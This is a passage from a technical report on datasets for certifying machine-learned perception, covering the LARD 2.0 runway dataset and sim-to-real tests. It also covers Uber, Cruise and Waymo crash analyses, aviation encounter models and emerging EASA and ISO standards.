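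| NASA taxi video | Taxiing | Over 33 hours | All | No |

LARD's roughly 1,800 video frames are almost the only real images in these datasets that show a runway from an approaching aeroplane, partly because such images are expensive to collect. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Airbus engineers, had few real images for *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* because each one required an aircraft with cameras to fly a landing. Their real images came from 27 American airports, and those from the same airport looked much alike. They add that regulations can restrict data collection in flight, and that flying outside normal conditions can be dangerous.

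Researchers also depend on aircraft operators for data. Chen and colleagues used a simulator because collecting many runway images from the air would have required an airline's cooperation. Waymo films city streets from its own driverless taxis, but pilotless air taxis probably won't be able to learn by flying in crowded airspace, according to Aerospace America. NASA's AIRVUE project has started to collect video with a camera pod under a helicopter. Nelson Brown, who leads the project, doesn't expect NASA to gather enough by itself and hopes that helicopter operators and air taxi companies will contribute.

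The small number of operators probably makes the shortage worse. Only an airline or a manufacturer can fit a calibrated camera to the nose of an airliner, whereas any driver can put dashcam video on YouTube.

Companies that have recordings often keep them private. Ducoffe and colleagues note that Daedalean, which has worked with both EASA and the FAA on runway detection, disclosed neither its networks nor its training data. The real images that Chigot and colleagues used are also private. Export controls on sensors and technology with military uses may prevent the release of other recordings, but this is an inference, and the papers on these datasets give other reasons.

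Dangerous events are the hardest to record. Amazon had to stage its encounters, and about 55% of them count as close encounters or possible collisions, a share that ordinary flights would not produce. Ella Atkins, a professor of aerospace engineering at Virginia Tech, told Aerospace America that contributors to NASA's dataset need protection from liability if their recordings show rule violations. Otherwise, she warned, the dataset would lack the pilot errors, sensor failures and bad weather that developers most need to study.

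### The approach cone and images of LARD 2.0

LARD 2.0 is the most detailed attempt so far to build a public landing dataset around an operational design domain. Bougacha and colleagues assume a landing system that draws a box around the runway, finds the runway's corners inside the box, and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The dataset is for training and testing the first of these steps.

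The ODD covers approaches from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the runway threshold, the line where the landing area begins. The aircraft may be up to 3 degrees to either side of the centreline, which is about 314 metres at the far end and 15 metres at the near end. Its vertical angle, measured from a point 305 metres beyond the threshold, must be between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees above the horizontal, which allows heights from about 200 to 570 metres at the far end. The nose may point up to 15 degrees down or 5 degrees up. The limits on roll and yaw (how far the nose points to one side of the runway's direction) become stricter as the aircraft gets closer.

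| Distance before the threshold | Yaw | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 metres | Up to 24° either way | Up to 30° either way |
| 4,500 to 2,500 metres | Up to 24° either way | Up to 15° either way |
| 2,500 to 280 metres | Up to 18.5° either way | Up to 10° either way |

The first LARD included only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. For the new version, Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite pictures, which left 260. These have about 980 runways, counting each direction of landing separately.

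For each runway, a program chose ten random camera positions in each of the three distance ranges. Five other programs then rendered the views from these positions. Three are virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), which lay satellite pictures over a model of the terrain, and two are flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). Each program should have produced about 30,000 images, but only 18,000 to 26,000 remained after the team removed faulty ones, such as views from inside a hillside.

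The labels required more work than in the first version because each program places the runways slightly differently, and an error of a few metres at one corner makes a label useless. Bougacha and colleagues therefore rendered every runway end from directly above in each program. They trained a detector to find the threshold stripes in these images and used the results to calculate separate corner coordinates for each program.

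Half of the airports are for training and half for testing, so a network can't score well by memorising the test runways, as it could with the streets in NAVSIM.

The images are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, so a 45-metre-wide runway spans only about seven pixels from 6,000 metres away.

### Scoring runways near the edge of the ODD

At an airport with parallel runways, an aircraft can be inside the cone of one runway and just outside the cone of the next. Bougacha and colleagues put the second runway in a separate class called "Extended ODD". A runway belongs to this class if at least one of the aircraft's values is outside its normal range but none is more than twice the limit.

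These runways make scoring difficult. Suppose the left runway is inside the ODD and the right one is slightly outside. One detector marks both, and another marks only the left. The first detector gets a false alarm if only the left runway counts as a target, and the second gets a miss if both count. Neither result is fair, because the two runways look almost the same and a tiny movement of the aircraft could change their classes.

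The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), averaged here over several required overlaps. Bougacha and colleagues define an extended version as

e-mAP = max mAP(I ∪ J), taken over every possible J ⊆ E.

I is the set of runways inside the ODD, E is the set just outside it, and J is any subset of E. The formula includes whichever runways from E give the detector its best score. In the example, the runway on the right would count as a target for the first detector but not for the second, so both would get a perfect score.

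Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector with only the runways inside the ODD as targets, and a second one with the borderline runways included.

| | Trained on runways inside the ODD | Trained with borderline runways too |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, runways inside the ODD only | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| mAP, borderline runways included | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| Extended score (e-mAP) | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Borderline runways found | 4,632 of 8,178 (57%) | 7,808 of 8,178 (95%) |

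The second detector scores seven points lower in the first row, but much of that difference comes from correctly detected borderline runways that were counted as false alarms. The extended score doesn't penalize these detections, and the second detector scores one point higher on it. Adding borderline runways to the training data therefore seems to do little harm to performance inside the ODD, and it makes the detector much more reliable just outside it.

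The first detector's extended score in the table, 68.8%, doesn't fit the definition. Because J may be empty, the extended score can never be lower than the ordinary score for runways inside the ODD, which is 69.7% for this detector. The published calculation apparently counts every borderline runway that the detector found, without checking whether leaving some out would give a better score. The 0.9-point difference is about as large as the second detector's one-point lead.

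The extended score is also too lenient to support some safety claims. It never penalises a detector for finding a borderline runway, but an aircraft cleared to land on the left runway must not steer towards the right one. An assessor would need to test separately whether the complete system steers towards the assigned runway.

### Training on one simulator and testing on another

Because the five programs rendered the same approaches, Bougacha and colleagues could change the image source while keeping the airports and camera positions almost the same. They trained eleven copies of one type of detector: five on a single source each, five on all sources but one, and the last on all five. They tested every copy on images from each source, at airports not in the training set.

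The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and badly on all others. Bougacha and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the simulator's runway models and textures. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps worked reasonably well on each other's images, since both programs lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, but less well on Google Earth and Flight Simulator. Of the five single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth did best overall. Google Earth combines satellite pictures with 3D buildings, so its images have something in common with both groups.

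The detector trained on all five sources had the best average. Those trained on four came close, even on the source left out of their training. One of these, trained without Google Earth, slightly outperformed the five-source detector on Flight Simulator images.

A developer who had trained and tested only with X-Plane would have seen good scores and no sign of a problem. BARS, AVOIDDS and NASA's simulated taxi images also come from X-Plane, so a high score on any of them could depend on details that no real camera would record. Smyers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of AVOIDDS and call for more research on the difference between simulated and real images.

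Testing a detector on a source left out of its training is a stricter check, and developers can do it without flying. But three of the five sources in LARD 2.0 use pictures taken from above, so leaving out one of those three doesn't make its images entirely new to the detector. None of the five reproduces a particular aircraft's lens, windscreen or sensor noise.

### Tests on real landings

*LARD 2.0* reports no score on real images. In a 2025 talk about the dataset, Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues showed a detector trained on all five of its sources running on video of a landing in Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset. They gave no score for the demonstration, which used a single approach in sunny weather. Other researchers have tested detectors, including the 2024 runway detector YOLO-RWY, on the real images in the first LARD. Dario and colleagues excluded those images because they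 had trained their network only on simulated ones.

Chigot and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took copies of a standard detector, pretrained on a large set of everyday photographs, and trained them further on 1,000 real daytime images, 10,000 simulated images from X-Plane 12, or both. They then tested the copies on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight airports that were not in any training set. The table gives average precision for the versions whose simulated training images were half day and half night.

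| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6% | 15.2% |
| Simulated only | 57.6% | 43.2% |
| Real and simulated | 66.8% | 43.4% |
| Real and simulated, with CARE | 67.5% | 43.8% |

CARE is a method that adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = detection loss + 0.1 × alignment loss.

The alignment loss increases when the network represents real and simulated runways differently, so training makes the two representations more similar. Adding this loss improved on simple mixing by less than one point in both conditions. The test images came from only eight airports, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

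The gain at night is far too large for that explanation. At night, a runway appears mainly as rows of lights, and a detector trained only on daytime runways scored 15%. Simulated night images raised the score by 28 points. Simulation can therefore prepare a detector for real conditions that its developers could not film. But even the best version scored almost 24 points lower at night than by day, and Chigot and colleagues could measure that difference only because they had real night images.

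In this experiment, a detector trained only on X-Plane images did about as well on real daytime images as one trained on real images, though the X-Plane set had ten times as many images from ten times as many airports. The earlier training on photographs may have helped, as Chigot and colleagues suggest. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the X-Plane detector's failure on other simulators in LARD 2.0, because the X-Plane images in the two experiments may have differed in quality, and a detector's performance on the five simulators may not predict its performance on real images.

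For certification, simulated images are more useful for training a detector and finding its weaknesses than for estimating its failure rate. Engineers have good reason to examine an angle at which the detector misses runways in every simulator. But if it finds every simulated runway, they still need images from real approaches to show that the result holds for their camera. Data from eight airports would support only a weak claim, even if the detector made no errors.

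### What LARD 2.0 leaves out

LARD 2.0 has no night images and no rain, fog or low cloud. Bougacha and colleagues kept to good weather because they wanted to compare all five programs, and some of them can't simulate anything else. They plan to use the two flight simulators to add clouds, darkness and different seasons. The real tests by Chigot and colleagues suggest that the scores would fall considerably, at least at night.

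The dataset also leaves out runways without striped threshold markings and airports with poor satellite pictures. Poor pictures may be more common in some parts of the world, which would then have too few airports in the test set.

The random camera positions cover the cone well, with every allowed angle equally likely. Real approaches presumably cluster around the centreline and the normal descent path, so engineers would need recorded flight paths to convert a score on these images into a failure rate per landing. The generator can already render approaches from such recordings.

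The dataset has no video sequences and covers only the first of the landing system's three steps. The ODD ends 280 metres before the threshold, where an aircraft on a normal three-degree descent is still about 30 metres above the runway. A system that guides the aircraft to the ground would need other evidence for the rest of the landing.

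## Evidence from vehicles and aircraft in service

Vehicles in service can encounter situations that a dataset's makers did not choose to film or render. After an accident, investigators can often reconstruct what the software computed from moment to moment. They can then judge whether better data would have exposed the fault beforehand, or whether the fault lay in the design or in how people supervised the vehicle.

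### The Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Software was controlling the car, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

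| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and along the next lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
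| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. Within the software's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 miles per hour, and at that speed it covered 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. A correct prediction within the first three and a half seconds after detection would have prevented the crash.

Two design decisions made the software unlikely to predict the pedestrian's path correctly. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber's engineers had specified to avoid false alarms. It then didn't brake hard, because the engineers had ruled out emergency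 braking when a crash was no longer avoidable.

The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

A test set with people pushing bicycles at night would probably have revealed the unstable classification, but only if testers had scored whole sequences, because the software could have scored almost perfectly on finding an object in each frame. Uber had many chances to collect such data. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks, but Uber did not require the software to handle such people.

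Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which detected the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the software would brake in time for other pedestrians, since the engineers knew about this crash when they changed the software.

### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned.

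Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the accident for Cruise, concluded that the taxi could not have predicted it, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. But almost five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for her and another car were consistent with the two colliding. Its software did not check for collisions between other road users. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking at that moment would still have avoided hitting her.

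The taxi's software then misclassified the impact as a side collision. The woman's feet and lower legs were in a camera's view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. It stopped again only because her body made a wheel slip.

Images of people partly under a car might have exposed the perception failure, but only if someone had thought to make them. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi should have tracked the woman. A simpler measure would have been a design rule that, after a collision that might involve a person, the car stays where it is until a human has checked. General Motors recalled all 950 Cruise cars so that they would stay stationary in similar cases (Krisher, 2023).

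Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman attributes the behaviour to functional insufficiencies, the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses. He also points out that the taxi had gained 8 miles per hour in the 2.6 seconds when the woman first walked across its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, so the prediction would have counted as correct on a benchmark for predicting movement, even though California's road rules require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

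### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. This is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo explained the cause in a recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The taxis had a feature to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the taxis predicted the behaviour of other road users. With that release, the software sometimes treated a taxi that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as being in the way, and the taxi drove on.

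The taxis' failure was mainly one of prediction and planning, because they had already begun to yield to the bus. Labelled photographs of school buses would not have revealed it. Testers needed a closed-loop test in which a simulated or real bus kept its lights flashing while the taxi waited.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October after noticing an increase in such events, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected vehicles had corrected software. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In October 2025, NHTSA said the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so vehicles running the faulty release drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks after its broad deployment, or about 1.5 million miles per citation. At that rate, a road test would need about 4.5 million miles to have a 95% chance of producing at least one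 citation, while a staged test with a bus could take minutes.

Waymo said the update made its taxis better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the violations continued. In early December, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24.

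NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case on 12 January 2026. The taxi stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. Better training images might have made the query unnecessary, but the wrong answer was a failure of supervision.

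In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency has not reached a finding and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Citations don't capture every violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, but Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, expects that similar cases go unrecorded where buses lack cameras.

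Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 show the same division between perception and design. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a taxi on a faster road may detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. More pictures of floods would not necessarily help, since the taxi has already detected the water. The other recall concerns taxis that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA says the planned remedy includes detecting these zones, so recordings of them would be useful. While working on both remedies, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) by tightening weather limits and reducing freeway driving.

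### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Crash rates give a broader picture than individual investigations. A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, compared the company's taxis with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles that the taxis drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer with suspected serious injuries or deaths.

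The human baseline comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drove in the same areas. The researchers limited it to passenger vehicles on surface streets and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drove most. Because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, the researchers also divided the human rate for those crashes by 0.68, which makes it almost 1.5 times as high. Without this correction, an 80% reduction would still be about 71%, so the correction alone doesn't explain a difference this large.

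The evidence that these taxis had fewer injury crashes in these cities is strong, although it comes from the company that runs them. The taxis have not driven far enough to provide much evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 0.6 fatal injuries over the same distance, so even zero deaths would not have shown a difference between the taxis and human drivers. The result also does not apply to freeways or snow.

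Software changes are a harder problem for the comparison. It ends seven months before the release that caused the school bus violations, and it pools the results of many earlier releases. Even a comparison that included the autumn of 2025 might have missed the problem, because none of the violations caused a crash. When the Austin district complained, Waymo replied that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human benchmarks, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That is consistent with the 92% figure, but it is an average over all driving, so it doesn't show how the vehicles behave in the one situation the district complained about.

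### Encounter models

Aviation engineers turned service records into test cases long before they considered neural networks. An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. Engineers fit it to radar records of real traffic, draw random encounters from it and simulate each one with and without a collision-avoidance system. They used early encounter models to assess one such system, TCAS, in the 1980s.

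MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US government, built the models behind the ACAS X family. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues described them in *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk* (2010). The researchers used months of recordings from radars across the United States and modelled two kinds of encounter separately. When at least one aircraft is in contact with air traffic control, a controller has often intervened, so the movements of the two aircraft are related. The researchers therefore found pairs of aircraft that had come near each other in the recordings and modelled each pair together. Pilots flying by sight without a controller move independently until they see each other, so for these encounters the researchers modelled single flights and combined them at random. This gave them far more data than the few close encounters on record.

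Each model is a Bayesian network, a set of probability tables that specify how each variable depends on a few others:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The variables include the type of airspace, altitude, speed, climb rate and turn rate. The "parents" of a variable are those it depends on directly. To generate a flight, a computer draws a type of airspace, then an altitude typical of that airspace, and so on. It then draws changes in speed, climb and turn from one second to the next.

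This structure greatly reduces the data needed. Seven variables, each divided into ten ranges, have ten million combinations, and most would never appear in the records. If each variable depends on at most two others, the tables need no more than 7,000 entries. The model can then produce plausible encounters that no radar recorded, provided the researchers chose the right dependencies.

The main result is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose 20,000 of a million simulated encounters end this way without the system and 1,600 with it, so the risk ratio is 0.08. If aircraft have encounters like the simulated ones once per 1,000 flight hours, the rate of near collisions with the system is 0.001 × 0.0016, or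 1.6 per million hours. Engineers would also look for near collisions that occur only because the system gave an advisory.

The designers of ACAS X calculated its tables with a simple model of aircraft motion, then tested them on encounters from the more realistic Lincoln Laboratory models. When the results were poor, they adjusted the penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts, then recalculated and retested the tables. Because they could draw new encounters for each test, the system could not succeed by fitting a fixed set of cases. It could still benefit from an error in the encounter model, since the error would affect every draw.

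Encounter models are more representative than the public landing datasets because they take the frequency of each altitude and speed from recorded traffic, whereas LARD 2.0 makes every allowed approach angle equally likely. The records are incomplete, because radar can miss aircraft that fly low or carry no transponder, and they become outdated when new kinds of aircraft change the traffic. An encounter model can supply realistic flight paths to a camera simulator, but it contains no information about haze, glare or worn runway markings.

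### Learned perception in certified aircraft

No machine-learned perception component is publicly known to have entered certified use in a crewed civil aircraft. PilotEye, from Daedalean and the US avionics maker Avidyne, is one of the most advanced candidates and uses cameras and neural networks to spot other aircraft. By the end of 2025, neither the FAA nor EASA had announced its approval. A system approved since then would have been in service for less than a year, which is too short to support a claim about rare failures.

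Highly automated systems can be certified. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can land a small aircraft after the pilot becomes incapacitated, but it relies on satellite positioning instead of interpreting camera images. Some small drones use neural networks to avoid obstacles, but they generally fly under operating rules that don't require certification of the aircraft's design, so their record is not a precedent for certifying an airliner.

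### Why service records come too late

Experience in service can reveal how people behave around a system, which test images do not show. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The collision avoidance system TCAS had issued instructions for a cargo aircraft to descend and a Russian airliner to climb, but the Russian crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft doesn't follow them. Experience in service also shows how often situations occur in practice, and it includes situations that nobody thought to test.

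But an authority deciding on a first approval has no such record, because the product is not yet in service. Developers can get some of this evidence from shadow mode, in which the software receives live sensor data while a person drives or flies. In the school bus cases, shadow mode could have shown the software planning to move off while the human driver waited. It would have helped little with the Cruise dragging, which began only after the taxi itself had hit someone.

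Service records also depend on honest reporting. A law firm's report released by Cruise (2024) found that more than 100 employees knew one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video, but in most of the initial meetings they didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it.

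Under DO-178C, a developer can offer service history as supporting evidence for software already in use. The developer has to show that the software was used in similar conditions, that users reported failures reliably and that any changes to the software were controlled. Developers may find these requirements hard to meet after retraining a network. Waymo's August release, for example, changed the behaviour of a fleet that had already driven 100 million miles.

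## What a representative benchmark would need

A system up for first approval has no service record, so the authority depends on data that the developers collected beforehand. Regulators and standards bodies have begun to set out what those data should be like, and they broadly agree that a dataset should be complete and representative. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to measure either property for camera images.

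### Draft rules for aviation

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some on data quality. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own EU safety laws. Instead, regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write AI rules under those laws. The legal texts in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* list the few articles that do apply directly.

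For aviation, this has led to NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment in which EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The specifications cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), a second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. The table combines Ryan's account with dates from EASA (2026) and from EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European working group that is writing an industry standard.

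| Text | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as early guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026. Comments closed in August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (industry standard) | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

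Manufacturers do not yet have to follow any of these texts. In Issue 02, EASA lists the completeness and representativeness of datasets among the main challenges, and says the paper is not definitive guidance. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced automation, where the human user may not be present (EASA, 2026).

In September 2026, EASA gave a more practical idea of its expectations in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It suggested that the authorities ask applicants how they selected and labelled their data, whether the data are representative, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The amount of evidence should grow with the safety risk and with how heavily people rely on the system.

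ED-324, which the engineering body SAE International will publish as ARP6983, should contain the detailed process. Under it, developers would set system-level requirements for data quality before building the model. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at an FAA meeting, reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. At that time the two bodies hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026. A collection of worked use cases is now due in June 2027.

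The standard's first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers also can't use it above software level C, which normally corresponds to a major failure. A runway finder that guides an airliner to the ground in fog would probably need a higher level, while one that gives the pilot an extra cross-check might not. The first edition will therefore leave open what data developers need for software whose failure would be most dangerous.

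In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favours introducing AI step by step and relying on industry standards where possible. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), held by the US transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### The difficulty of measuring completeness

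EASA also commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project on machine learning approval, to study how developers could meet its expectations. In *MLEAP* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues drew on more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. They tried the most promising methods on small research datasets, then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu tables.

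They found almost no tools designed to measure completeness or representativeness. Developers have to build indicators from more general measures, such as the similarity between samples or entropy, which is higher when a dataset is spread more evenly over its categories. The methods gave some results for tables and images but nothing useful for speech. None could isolate the influence of even a few of the factors, so experts still had to analyze the results carefully.

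Better tools would solve only part of the problem. To measure completeness objectively, engineers have to know everything the system may encounter, and to measure representativeness, they also have to know how often each thing occurs. Nobody knows the full range of camera images of runways or how often each kind occurs. Representativeness can also conflict with coverage of rare cases, and Galibert and colleagues expect the operational design domain (ODD) to determine the right balance between them.

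EASA's full MLEAP report, from a project on approving aviation systems, includes experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a research dataset of clothing images. Starting with research images is a reasonable way to check that a method works before applying it to aircraft.

### Standards for cars

Carmakers can already use ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in 2024. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* found that the documentation of the best-known driving datasets contains little information about two of the properties the specification lists, completeness and representativeness, so a carmaker would have to collect that information itself.

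UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain (ODD). The standard doesn't prescribe a test set or a passing score. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has taken a similar approach in its work on automated driving systems, combining a safety case with tests, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring in service.

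In March 2025, Britain and Germany proposed a separate UN working group on AI in vehicles. The group would start by reviewing the literature and writing guidance on good practice, so the UN will probably not issue detailed rules on datasets soon.

A manufacturer could include a benchmark result in a safety case, but would have to explain why the benchmark's images match the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). Engineers have developed this kind of explanation in the most detail for aircraft.

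### From a landing to an image

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, applied a draft of ED-324 to a runway detector. They then checked the LARD landing dataset, which several of them had helped to build, against the result. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) works through a comparable process for collision avoidance.

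Cappi and colleagues started with the geometry of a landing and set a range for each of the six values that define LARD's approach cone. They measured the aircraft's position from the aiming point, 300 metres beyond the runway threshold.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the runway's centreline to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | 2.2° to 3.8° |
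| Sideways angle from the centreline | Up to 4° either way |
| Yaw, relative to the runway's direction | Up to 10° either way |
| Pitch | 8° nose down to level |
| Roll | Up to 10° either way |

At three nautical miles, these angles allow the aircraft to be between about 213 and 369 metres high and up to 389 metres to either side of the centreline.

They then restricted the ODD to one fully visible runway with striped markings. They allowed only one runway because a detector alone can't determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. Cappi and colleagues stress that such restrictions must be reported to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who may need to change the design.

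The requirement for a fully visible runway also conflicts with the table of ranges. At 0.08 nautical miles from the aiming point, the aircraft is already about 150 metres past the threshold, so the runway's near corners are behind it. An engineer who checked each parameter against its range would accept a position that the ODD excludes.

Cappi and colleagues also limited the ODD to clear daylight, because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. This is acceptable only if pilots restrict their use of the finished system to clear daylight, when they need help least. The researchers later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can produce other conditions.

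The next step was to work out where the runway can appear in the image. One matrix converts the position of a point on the ground into a position relative to the camera: X metres to the right, Y metres down and Z metres ahead. A second matrix converts that into pixel coordinates:

u = f·X/Z + c_u and v = f·Y/Z + c_v,

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c_u, c_v) is the centre of the image.

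Suppose the image is 1,024 pixels square, the field of view is 60°, and the camera points straight along the aircraft's nose. The focal length is about 887 pixels. If the aircraft is on the shallowest path with its nose 8° down, the aiming point is 5.8°, or 90 pixels, above the centre of the image. On the steepest path with the nose level, it is 3.8°, or 59 pixels, below the centre. With the wings level and the runway straight ahead, the aiming point therefore always falls within a band about 150 pixels high. The sideways angle and yaw together can move it up to 14°, or 221 pixels, to either side.

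Engineers can require that the dataset's aiming points fill that region, slightly enlarged to allow for roll, and that the dataset exclude images with the aiming point near the top edge. A different lens or camera angle would change the region, so a dataset that fits one aircraft may not fit another.

### What the detector should look at

Geometry doesn't cover the content of the scene, so Cappi and colleagues asked which elements of an image a person would use to recognise a runway. They sorted these "concepts" into four groups. The last column lists the data requirements that seem to follow from their definitions.

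| Concepts | Examples | What the data should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Primary: essential for recognising a runway | Four-sided shape, clear edges, main markings | Runways with these features at every distance from which a camera can see them |
| Secondary: helpful but not essential | Control tower, tyre marks, taxiways | Runways with and without them |
| Tertiary: should make no difference | Colour of the vegetation, mountains, water | Many varied surroundings |
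| Quaternary: evidence that the object is not a runway | Cars or a central barrier, as on a motorway | Objects that resemble runways |

The relevant concepts change with distance. From a few kilometres away, a detector must rely mainly on the runway's shape, because the runway number and other details are too small to see. At that distance, a straight stretch of motorway can look much the same.

Cappi and colleagues suggest using explanation methods, which estimate the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer, to see which concepts a trained detector relies on. If it relies on green grass beside the runway, the developers may need more images of runways surrounded by snow or sand.

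The fourth group reveals a gap in LARD. The dataset has no scenes without a runway, because the ODD requires a complete runway in every image. Testers can count false alarms beside a runway, but they can't measure how often the detector would report a runway in a scene that has none.

### LARD against its four requirements

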